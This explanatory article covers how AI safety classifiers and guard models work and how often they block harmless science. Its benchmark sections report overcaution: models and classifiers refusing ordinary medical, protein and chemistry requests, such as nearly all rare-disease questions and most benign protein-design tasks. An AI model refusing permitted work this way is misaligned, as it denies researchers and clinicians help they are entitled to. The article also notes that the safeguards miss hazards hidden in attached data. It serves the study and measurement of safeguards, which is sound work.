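# Why AI safety classifiers misfire on scientific names and specialist identifiers

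## What is a safety classifier, and which scientific strings give it trouble?

A safety classifier is a model or filter, separate from the main AI model, that labels a request or an answer as allowed or blocked. AI companies use classifiers mainly to stop their chatbots from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. Many classifiers are themselves small language models, usually called guard models, and their developers often publish them for others to use.

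Classifiers let some dangerous requests through and block some harmless ones. Scientists have particular reason to notice the blocked harmless requests, because they ask about the same substances and organisms that a weapon-maker might. Their writing is also full of strings that hardly anyone outside the field can read, such as registry numbers, protein codes, and whole molecules written as lines of letters and brackets.

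### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers it. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 with both kinds of classifier. It had trained them on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless prompts and answers, which it generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow. Under those rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class in the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

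Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains why the company gave up this arrangement. An answer can look harmless until it is read with the question that prompted it, so a single "exchange" classifier now reads both together. This took 50% more computing power. To reduce the computation, Anthropic added a probe that screens every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The probe needs almost no extra computing because it uses the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes while producing an answer. A flag from the probe doesn't affect the user, so many false alarms are acceptable at this stage. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, a United Nations University summary of the work.

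Classifiers also check more than what the user types. On the Fable models, Anthropic's most capable public line, the checks cover files, web search results, connected services and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A string in a chemist's attached data sheet can therefore trigger a block.

A safety classifier normally reaches its yes-or-no verdict by giving each request or exchange a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold chosen by the company. In the design that UNU summarises, the final score is a weighted sum, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the larger classifier. If, to use invented scores, the probe gives an exchange 0.6 and the larger classifier gives it 0.2, the final score is 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.42. The system would send the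 answer if the threshold were 0.5 but block it if the threshold were 0.4. Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous requests but also more harmless ones, and some companies set it low on purpose to leave a safety margin.

### Blocks by a classifier, refusals by the model

The main model can also decline a request without any classifier, because its developer trained it to. A company can ship either mechanism without the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* lists safety classifiers only for Fable 5. OpenAI also uses several layers, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists refusals by the model, system-level monitors, and later offline detection. For the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes scanning certain conversations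 to stop unsafe output during generation.

After a classifier blocks a request, the user may get no answer, or may get one from a less capable model, which is called a fallback. In Claude's own apps, a request to a Fable model that is blocked for biology currently goes to Claude Opus 5. Developers who use the model through its programming interface (the API) must turn on fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*; otherwise they receive a refusal. It is best to use "refusal" for any outcome in which the user gets no answer for safety reasons, because outsiders often can't tell whether the model or a classifier caused it.

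In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) distinguish classifier blocks from the model's own refusals but write that the Claude API returns both with the same stop reason, "refusal". A separate category field names the classifier responsible ("bio", "cyber" and so on), but it can be empty, which Anthropic describes as normal and permanent. Inspect, a widely used evaluation tool, relabels the "refusal" stop reason as "content_filter", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*. If Bricken and colleagues are right about the shared stop reason, some of the model's own refusals will also be labelled "content_filter".

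In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5 eight sets of medical questions. They counted a response as a refusal if the stop reason indicated one or the text matched a list of refusal phrases. On one set of specialist exam questions, 266 of the 305 refusals contained no text, which is consistent with a block before the model had written anything. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, but the system still stopped them. Both patterns suggest a classifier, but the team concluded that they could not tell from outside whether the one Anthropic had documented was responsible.

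They also found it odd that no refused question had fallen back to another model. Fallback may not have been requested. Bricken and colleagues state that it has to be requested in every API call, and Okonkwo and colleagues do not report having done so. They also do not list the category among the logged fields, though it would have settled part of the question.

Other testers deliberately pool the two causes. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026), a set of chemistry tests, groups together answers that gave away some relevant chemistry before ending, whether the model backed out or the provider's safety mechanism cut it off. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, measures how well model-level and system-level safeguards work in combination. OpenAI, by contrast, runs its published tests of the model's own safety behaviour with the system-level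 safeguards off. Two correct refusal rates for the same model can therefore measure different things.

### Counting the errors

Research on classifiers often uses four measures. The true positive rate is the share of hazardous requests that the classifier blocks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are hazardous. Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A J of 1 means that the classifier blocks every hazardous request and no harmless ones. If a classifier blocks everything, both rates are 1, so its J is 0, the same as for one that blocks nothing.

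These measures can give very different impressions of one classifier. In an invented example, a classifier with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5% screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are hazardous.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

J is 0.95 − 0.005 = 0.945, which is excellent. Precision is 95 out of roughly 5,095, or 1.9%. More than 98 blocks in every 100 land on someone harmless, and the classifier isn't a bad one. Hazardous requests are simply so rare that a tiny slice of the harmless traffic outnumbers them. If p is the share of requests that are hazardous (the base rate), then

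precision = (true positive rate × p) / (true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)).

With p at one in ten thousand, precision is low unless the false positive rate is very small. Anthropic reports that its two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, the invented case would have about 500 false blocks instead of 5,000, and precision would be 16%. For even half of the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.01%.

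An average false positive rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. Suppose that 10,000 of the million requests come from working chemists and biologists, and that all 5,000 false blocks fall on them. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but the rate for these scientists is about 50%. This case is extreme, but it shows how a company can accurately report a very low error rate while its product is nearly unusable for a laboratory.

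J counts a percentage point of missed hazards as just as bad as a percentage point of blocked harmless requests, and hardly anyone who worries about biological weapons would accept that weighting. It is useful for comparing classifiers on one test set, but it doesn't determine where the threshold should be.

### Seven ways to name a molecule or a protein

An identifier is a string that points to a substance, gene or protein. Aspirin has at least five in common use. The table below also includes two identifiers for other substances. One is the code for EGFR, a human receptor protein on the cell surface that takes part in many cancers. The other is a drug company's internal code for gefitinib, a lung cancer drug that acts on EGFR.

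| Identifier | Example | What the string alone gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Common name | aspirin | nothing about structure |
| Systematic name | 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid | which groups of atoms, attached where |
| SMILES | `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O` | atoms, bonds and rings |
| InChI | `InChI=1S/C9H8O4/c1-6(10)13-8…` (opening only; the full string is about twice as long) | formula, connections, positions of hydrogen |
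| CAS number | 50-78-2 | nothing |
| UniProt accession | P00533 | nothing |
| Company code | ZD1839 | at most, the company |

A chemist who had never heard of aspirin could draw the molecule from its systematic name, its SMILES string or its InChI, because each describes the structure. The systematic name, "2-acetyloxybenzoic acid", means benzoic acid with an acetyloxy group at position 2. SMILES writes a molecule's structure as one line of characters. C stands for carbon, O for oxygen and the equals sign for a double bond. Round brackets enclose a side branch, and the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. The InChI gives the formula, C9H8O4, and then lists which numbered atoms connect to which.

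Structural notations have quirks that affect software. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) points out that one molecule can have several valid SMILES strings, and gives another one for aspirin, `O=C(O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O`, which looks like a different substance. Atoms that are neighbours in the molecule can also end up far apart in the string. InChI, an international standard, allows each molecule exactly one string, but that string is longer and harder for a person to read.

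The other identifiers are labels, so a reader has to know or look up what they refer to. The Chemical Abstracts Service, a division of the American Chemical Society, assigns CAS numbers in order of registration. The last digit is calculated from the others to catch typing errors, and none of the digits encode any chemistry. For aspirin (50-78-2), multiplying the other digits from right to left by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and adding the results gives 8 + 14 + 0 + 20 = 42, which ends in 2. P00533 is the entry for a receptor in UniProt, the main public database of proteins, but nothing in those six characters indicates a receptor. Company codes can be impossible to look up, because a firm may use one for years before it publishes what the compound is. Common names also work like labels, but people write about aspirin so often that the word appears in many different contexts in a language model's training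 data.

Language models respond differently to a drug's common name than to strings that encode its structure. In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) asked seven models the same questions about 896 approved drugs, changing only the identifier. Some questions required recalling a fact, such as what the drug is used for, and others could be answered from the structure, such as whether the molecule contains a benzene ring. A 14-billion-parameter model specialised for chemistry got 38.8% of the drug uses right with the common name and 2.1% with SMILES. On the benzene ring question, it scored 76.7% with the common name and 94.6% with SMILES. Results with the systematic name followed the same pattern as SMILES. All seven models did better with the common name on recall and better with SMILES on structure.

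Saadi and Wang found that the chemistry model often failed to give a drug's use from its SMILES string even when it could identify the molecule. For 62 of the drugs, the model could write the correct name when it saw the SMILES string, but it gave the right use for those same drugs only 3.2% of the time from SMILES, against 40.3% from the name. Adding the name next to the SMILES string restored nearly all the lost accuracy, so the model had information about the drugs' uses that it failed to retrieve from the string alone.

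None of the seven models is a safety classifier, and a question about a drug's use is not a judgement about harm. Still, a guard model is a language model, often a smaller one than these, and it would be surprising if it handled all seven rows of the table equally well. (How such a model cuts a string into tokens, the fragments it actually works on, may also matter.)

### What counts as a misfire

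The false positive rate depends on someone's judgment of which requests are harmless, and that person may disagree with the company that wrote the rules. "Misfire" is a narrower term, meaning a block on a request that the classifier's own policy would allow. If the policy prohibits the request, the block is intended, even if the person asking is harmless.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's filters covered weapons-related tasks and were "not intended to block general scientific discussion", according to Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*. On the same page, Anthropic also warns developers that git commit hashes and other hexadecimal sequences can trigger the filters. A commit hash is a long string of digits and letters that software computes to label a saved version of some code, and it has nothing to do with weapons. The stated policy doesn't forbid commit hashes, so blocking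 one is a misfire. Anthropic explains that the classifiers are sensitive to patterns resembling attempts to disguise a request.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists virology among the dual-use subjects (those useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm) that the classifier blocks on purpose. So when a virologist's question to Fable 5 goes to a weaker model, the classifier is working as its makers intended, even though the virologist may be harmless and have every right to be annoyed.

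Anthropic uses "false positive" for both cases. It first defines false positives as blocks on "out-of-scope" content, which is close to a misfire, but later applies the term to low-risk requests inside the safety margin, which it blocks deliberately. Whether a block is a misfire also depends on the policy at the time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, which it says was intentional, and in August it rewrote the classifier's rules to allow everyday questions such as how to read a lab result. Blocking that question was intended in June but would have been a misfire by September.

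Okonkwo and colleagues compared their medical questions with one of Anthropic's published examples of what the classifier was for, predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell. They judged that ordinary exam questions and rare-disease cases fell well outside its scope. But the guide by Bricken and colleagues, published on launch day, had already announced fallback "on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity". On that wording, most of the refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues recorded followed the announced policy.

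## How often are harmless scientific requests blocked?

Fable 5 refused 28% (1,945) of the 6,845 medical questions that Okonkwo and colleagues put to it. They published in July 2026, before Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules in August, so the figures describe the model roughly as it launched. The rate varied widely between question sets.

| Test | What it asks for | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
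|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | answers to medical licensing exams | 1,273 | 222 (17.4%) |
| PubMedQA | a conclusion from a research abstract | 1,000 | 200 (20.0%) |
| MedXpertQA, text | answers to specialist exams | 2,450 | 305 (12.4%) |
| RareBench | a rare disease that fits a list of symptoms | 1,122 | 1,115 (99.4%) |
| MedXpertQA, images | answers about clinical images | 400 | 32 (8.0%) |
| PathVQA | answers about tissue under a microscope | 171 | 71 (41.5%) |
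| SLAKE and VQA-RAD | answers about radiology scans | 429 | 0 |

On the same tests, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused between 0% and 0.4% of the questions in the four text sets. Fable 5 missed 258 MedQA questions, mostly by refusing, but all three other models answered 215 of those correctly, so the refusals weren't triggered by difficulty.

Unreadable strings didn't trigger these blocks either, since the questions contained no registry numbers or SMILES. RareBench stores symptoms as codes, but Okonkwo and colleagues converted the codes to ordinary symptom names before asking. MedQA questions are written in plain exam prose.

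On two of the tests, the refusals cluster by subject. Step 1, the part of the American medical licensing exam that covers basic science, accounted for 92.3% of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused and 45.1% of those it answered. Among the image questions in MedXpertQA, those labeled "Basic Science" made up 62.5% of refusals, against a baseline of 13.6%. Many of the refused questions describe a patient but ask about antibody structure or how a drug acts on a receptor. This pattern fits a launch policy of blocking nearly all biology. The PathVQA refusals fit less well, since Fable 5 refused both questions about disease processes and purely descriptive ones.

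### Five explanations for the RareBench refusals

The near-total refusal on RareBench puzzled Okonkwo and colleagues most, and they tested five explanations. They rejected two after comparing groups of cases, but the comparisons are too weak to rule either out. Fable 5 refused 100.0% of cases with a symptom code linked to death and 98.6% of those without one. It refused 100.0% of cases dominated by disease mechanisms and 99.4% of those dominated by outward signs. When a model refuses 99.4% of all cases, any two groups will have refusal rates close to 100%, whether or not the feature that separates them matters.

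They also ruled out the length of the symptom list, on even thinner evidence: a comparison of two cases with 23 others.

The fourth explanation was the prompt's framing, which cast the model as a decision support system for a specialist. When the researchers asked again about all 1,115 refused cases in neutral terms, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 (90.7%), so they concluded that framing was mostly not the cause. Since they asked each question once and never repeated the original wording, some of the 104 new answers may be due to chance.

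The remaining explanation was the type of disease, which the researchers call the strongest signal. Refusal rates differed across RareBench's four sources: 99.7% for RAMEDIS, 85.4% for LIRICAL, 85.0% for MME and 48.8% for HMS. The refused RAMEDIS cases were mostly severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria. The HMS cases that got answers were mostly adult autoimmune diseases, such as lupus.

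Okonkwo and colleagues attribute these four rates to the original prompt, which can't be right. The groups contain 624, 369, 40 and 82 cases, which add up to the 1,115 cases they reran. Applying the rates gives 622 + 315 + 34 + 40 = 1,011 refusals, the total for the neutral rerun. Under the original prompt, only seven cases in all of RareBench were not refused, so 42 HMS cases can't have been answered.

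The disease pattern therefore shows which refusals persisted on a second attempt, but explains little about why Fable 5 refused almost everything the first time. Even in the rerun the pattern is loose. The model answered two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, and refused the other. Okonkwo and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the model's behaviour and found no cause for it.

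### One task, three proteins

A medical exam has no hazardous twin for each of its questions, so it can't show whether a model tells danger from its absence. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, built a test that has something close to one. It contains 47 sets of three prompts, all about computational work on proteins. Within a set, the task stays the same and the protein changes:

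- **Benign:** a human protein with no security flag.
- **Borderline:** a protein from an organism that needs a high-containment laboratory (biosafety level 3 of 4) or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- **Dual-use:** a toxin, or a protein from an organism that needs the highest containment or is a "select agent", the American legal term for the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins.

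In the sample set, the benign prompt is a request for a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, the receptor listed earlier as P00533. The borderline prompt replaces EGFR with a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use prompt replaces it with a staphylococcal toxin.

In May 2026 Weidener and colleagues gave all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, with the same one-line instruction to be a helpful research assistant. Three other language models judged most of the answers. In the table below, refusals include replies that deflect the question. As a control, the team also wrote 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse, and keeps their text private.

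| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Control | J, dual-use | J, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
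| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.0% | 5.5% | 14.0% | 72.0% | 0.081 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 2.6% | 8.9% | 48.0% | 0.064 | 0.454 |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% | 0.085 | 0.729 |
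| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.4% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 89.3% | 0.064 | 0.889 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 14.7% | −0.004 | 0.142 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 45.3% | 0.030 | 0.453 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 9.3% | 0.013 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

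Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6% or less of the harmless requests about ordinary human proteins, and the other six refused 32% or more. A low refusal rate isn't good in itself, because several of the models with rates near zero also answered nearly all of the control prompts.

The benign rates are less precise than Weidener and colleagues' margin of roughly six points either way suggests. Each rate rests on about 235 answers, but those come from only 47 different prompts, each asked five times. Repeating a prompt adds little information if a model nearly always reacts the same way. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 seem to do so, since they disagreed with each other on only six of 703 matched trials. If we count prompts instead of answers, a measured rate of 33% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 47%.

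### What counts as hazardous changes the ranking

The two J columns differ only in which requests the model is supposed to block. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 0.132, close to useless, when it is supposed to block the dual-use prompts, but 0.922, second only to Grok 4.20, when it is supposed to block the control prompts.

Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because they consider it the harder test and more important for biosecurity. But the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose. A protein that binds a bacterial toxin is a plausible starting point for an antidote or a diagnostic test, so a company could reasonably decide to let its model answer. The model would then lose points on the first J for following the company's policy. The control version avoids this problem, but it is an easier test because its prompts ask openly for something harmful.

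Grok 4.20 ranks first on both versions. On the dual-use version, it beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 because its rate of wrongly refusing benign prompts is 29 percentage points lower, although it lets through 18 points more of the dual-use prompts. Someone who considers one missed hazard worse than a hundred wrongful refusals would rank Claude Sonnet 4.6 higher.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 refused about a third of the benign prompts and all of the dual-use and control prompts. Opus 4.7 also refused all of the dual-use and control prompts, but its refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. J fell from 0.671 to 0.234, entirely because of false positives. Based on the majority result across each prompt's five trials, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Because all three versions were tested on the same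 prompts, the small number of prompts matters less for this comparison than for any single refusal rate.

Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration, and on their prompts it plainly was. Their test can't show whether Opus 4.7 became better at resisting users who disguise a harmful request. Such an improvement is one reason a company might accept more false positives.

### The protein matters, and so does the task

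Across the four Anthropic models combined, the refusal rate was 43.8% for human proteins, 93.1% for borderline proteins and 100% for dual-use proteins. The task was the same in each set, so something about the target caused the difference.

The protein's name may not have been the only thing the models responded to. In the sample set, the dual-use prompt labels its target a "select agent" in brackets, which amounts to a warning. A model could have responded to that label without recognising the toxin. The prompts also differ in small ways unrelated to risk, such as which structure-prediction program they mention and how tight the binding should be. Weidener and colleagues checked that no technical keyword appeared in only one tier, but the "select agent" label seems hard to reconcile with that check.

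The task itself also had a large effect on how often requests were blocked. The table below covers only human proteins with no security flag, and again pools the four Anthropic models.

| Task | Sets of prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's structure | 5 | 10.1% |
| Planning a laboratory protocol | 5 | 25.0% |
| Writing analysis scripts | 5 | 27.0% |
| Designing a protein that binds a target | 9 | 33.9% |
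| Designing a new protein from scratch | 6 | 39.2% |
| Designing a sequence | 6 | 48.3% |
| Designing an enzyme | 8 | 83.6% |
| Making a protein more stable | 3 | 100% |

A filter that only checked protein names against a list of dangerous ones would have allowed every request in this table. Before running the test, Weidener and colleagues ranked the tasks by how directly someone could act on the answer, and the refusal rates followed that ranking fairly closely, with some swaps in the middle. They interpret this as a policy that responds to what the user wants done. But they acknowledge that they never reworded the prompts or removed single words, so words like "enzyme" or "stability" could have triggered the refusals. The rows also contain few prompts, and the 100% refusal rate for stability comes from only three.

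Other companies' models refused different kinds of requests. The scripting prompts were meant as a second control, and a well-adjusted model would refuse almost none of them. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of them across the three tiers, compared with 57% of the structure prediction prompts. DeepSeek R1 refused few prompts, and nearly all of those were also scripting prompts. A biologist who switches providers may therefore find that different tasks are blocked.

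Several results suggest that Anthropic uses a filter outside the main model. The judges gave safety policy as the reason for 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models, and every refusal of a control prompt came back as filtered content. In a smaller experiment, Weidener and colleagues changed the standing instruction that accompanies each request. An instruction to refuse when in doubt raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0% to 86.7%. Across all the instructions they tried, the overall refusal rates of the two Claude models moved by no more than 6.7 percentage points. However, Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly refused more benign prompts when the instruction described the user as a credentialed researcher, 61.7% compared with 41.7% before.

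All five authors work at Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company in this field that runs a public leaderboard of the results. The leaderboard shows only the control version of J, which makes most models look considerably better than they do in the paper's main ranking.

### Harmless questions made from dangerous words

For *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (July 2026) used language models to generate 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 disciplines, including law and economics as well as chemistry and biology. They then made 600 harmless questions by "intent inversion". Each one reuses the trigger words of a hazardous question but asks about defence, detection or emergency response. The set is designed as a stress test, so its rates should not be taken as estimates of how often harmless requests are blocked in ordinary work.

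Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of the harmless questions and 54.5% of the hazardous ones, which gives a J of −0.20, worse than the 0 expected from refusing at random. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 56.7% of the harmless questions and 59.6% of the hazardous ones, for a J close to zero. GPT-5.4 also refused more harmless questions than hazardous ones (26.0% against 18.8%), but it refused far fewer of both than the Claude models.

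Some models, however, can usually distinguish harmless questions from hazardous ones despite the vocabulary. OpenAI's o3 refused 16.8% of the harmless questions and 82.2% of the hazardous ones, for a J of 0.65. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model than Sonnet, refused 8.8% and 61.2%.

The breadth of the subject matter may partly explain Sonnet's poor results. Anthropic's classifiers concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, so a question about exploiting a legal loophole could pass them and still count as a missed hazard. That would lower the 54.5% but would not explain the 74.8%. Trigger words are the obvious possible cause, but Li and colleagues' comparison can't confirm this because it doesn't include the same harmless questions with the trigger words removed.

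### Harmless questions written by biologists

*BioTIER*, also from July 2026, reports much lower rates. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) of SecureBio tested 52 models for both kinds of error. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions by hand. A model should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks, and always answer the other 144. The team asked each question ten times.

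Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 21.3%. The other heavily safeguarded Claude models refused between about 11% and 14%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes over-refusal as "a minority failure mode" for now. That is correct as a count of models, but the share of users affected could be larger if many of them use the models that refuse more often.

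Most of the wrongly refused questions came from themes that Marshall and colleagues call close to the boundary. These themes, 10 of the 24 harmless ones, cover general or widely known facts about risky subjects such as virology and biosafety. On this evidence, the stricter models put the boundary in the wrong place, at least in the judgement of SecureBio's specialists, rather than blocking biology at random. Claude models also refused conceptual questions more often than other companies' models, which mainly refused practical ones.

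The results give some independent support to the finding about Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% of the hazardous questions, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 (94.1%), but it refused clearly more of the harmless ones. Its J was about 0.74, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for Opus 4.6, a far smaller drop than on the protein-design prompts.

A stricter model need not block more harmless questions. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026, some weeks after their first run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had gone from refusing 45.5% of the hazardous questions to 73.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter outside the model: blocks of that kind went from none of its refusals to nearly all of them. Yet its rate on harmless questions moved by no more than about two points. Over the same weeks GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% on the hazardous questions and Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%,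 while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. None of the four had changed its name. A refusal rate without a date is therefore not worth much. (Several AI firms helped to pay for the development of BioTIER; SecureBio states that funders had no part in the design or the analysis.)

### Tasks from published research

All of these tests use single questions. Biologists increasingly give whole tasks, with data files attached, to AI agents that run software and take many steps, and a refusal at any step can end the task.

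In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse harmless scientific requests, using 61 routine tasks, each adapted from a published study. One is a request for small proteins that would bind to cobra toxin, as in antivenom development. They tested 16 combinations of model and agent program, covering ten models, and ran each task three times per combination. Refusal rates on the routine tasks ranged from 7% to 74%, and Claude Opus models had the highest rates.

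The team also wrote 46 tasks that look innocent but conceal a hazard in the attached data. Nearly every combination refused these less often than the routine tasks, partly because the team kept alarming words out of the requests, while the routine tasks are full of terms such as "pathogen". The comparison shows that the safeguards miss well-hidden dangers and stop openly described research. It doesn't give a fair estimate of how often they would refuse ordinary hazardous requests compared with ordinary harmless ones.

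Wintermute and colleagues judge refusals of their 61 tasks against the standards of scientific journals. By that measure, a system that refuses these tasks is stricter than the review that allowed the original work to be published. They don't claim that an ideal agent would accept all of the tasks.

Their split between blocks by the provider's filters and refusals by the model is more useful for identifying causes. A filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Most of the other combinations showed the same imbalance. However, LatchBio, the company behind much of the work, acknowledges in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that the benchmark couldn't separate classifiers from other system-level causes. The imbalance also isn't universal, since nearly all of the refusals came from the model itself when LatchBio later tested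 Grok 4.6.

LatchBio and its partner American Wetware also have a commercial interest that deserves some weight, since both work in biotechnology and strict safeguards get in their way. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, co-author Patrick Boyle of American Wetware says of using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration". His complaint shows why the benchmark is worth having, but it is also a reason to look closely at which tasks it includes.

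Refusals can affect which model is most useful. A separate LatchBio benchmark tests how well models work out what a new pathogen or variant does. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate on one measure, at 50.3%, but Grok 4.6 led with 44.1% when refusals counted as failures.

### Why one model has several rates

The same models appear in several of these tests, and their rates on harmless requests hardly agree.

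| Model | Weidener and colleagues: work on human proteins | Marshall and colleagues: specialists' questions | Li and colleagues: reused trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | about 11–14% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | about 2% or less | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | about 2% or less | 22.8% |

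GPT-5.5 is the most striking case, answering practically every harmless question from SecureBio's specialists but refusing more than half of the protein tasks. The specialists' questions are mostly short and conceptual, whereas the protein prompts ask for a method with steps and software. Both figures can be right if a company is more careful with instructions than with explanations. Protein engineers would run into GPT-5.5's safeguards regularly, though students would hardly notice them.

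Opus 4.8 refused at most 0.4% of the text questions from Okonkwo and colleagues but more than a tenth of the specialists' harmless questions, which are closer to dangerous subjects. Chemistry has been studied less than biology, but Wang and colleagues published results for Fable 5 on harmless chemistry controls in August 2026. They excluded answers that broke off after giving some relevant chemistry. Fable 5 refused 26% to 39% of the remaining controls, depending on its effort setting.

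These percentages don't estimate the share of real requests that a system wrongly blocks, because every team chose questions from sciences that the safeguards monitor, and most looked for difficult ones. Anthropic has the traffic data, and Okonkwo and colleagues quote its average for Fable 5 as under 5% of sessions. That figure and a 99.4% refusal rate on rare diseases can both be true, because hardly any sessions are about them.

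## Does the verdict change when the same substance is written differently?

The tests described so far changed several things at once. In Weidener and colleagues' sample prompts, for example, the new protein came with a warning label. A cleaner test keeps the molecule and the request fixed and changes only the molecule's name or identifier. Asking how to make aspirin is the same request as asking how to make 50-78-2, which is aspirin's CAS number, so if only one is refused, the difference in wording caused the refusal.

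A single mismatched pair may still be chance, because models don't always answer the same prompt in the same way, so testers need to repeat prompts or test many molecules. A model may also fail to identify the molecule a string refers to, and a careless count could mistake a reply like "I don't know what 50-78-2 is" for a safety refusal.

### 282 molecules in four notations

Wang and colleagues tested this with requests for chemical syntheses. They chose 50 benign molecules and 232 from five controlled categories: substances banned in sport, poisons, explosives, scheduled drugs and chemical warfare agents. They wrote each molecule as a common name, a SMILES string, an InChI and, for all but one, a CAS number. They tested eleven models, most of them at three settings of reasoning effort, which controls how long a model reasons before answering.

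Every response went into one of five classes:

- a clean refusal
- a full answer
- a partial disclosure, the kind of answer that breaks off after giving some relevant chemistry
- a failure to identify the molecule
- a confident answer about the wrong molecule

The published refusal rate is the number of clean refusals divided by clean refusals plus full answers. Leaving out unidentified molecules prevents a failure to recognise a molecule from being counted as a refusal, but it makes the rates for different notations harder to compare. If a model recognises only 30 of the 50 benign molecules from their CAS numbers, its CAS rate is based on those 30, which are probably the best known. The paper doesn't give the number of unidentified molecules for each notation.

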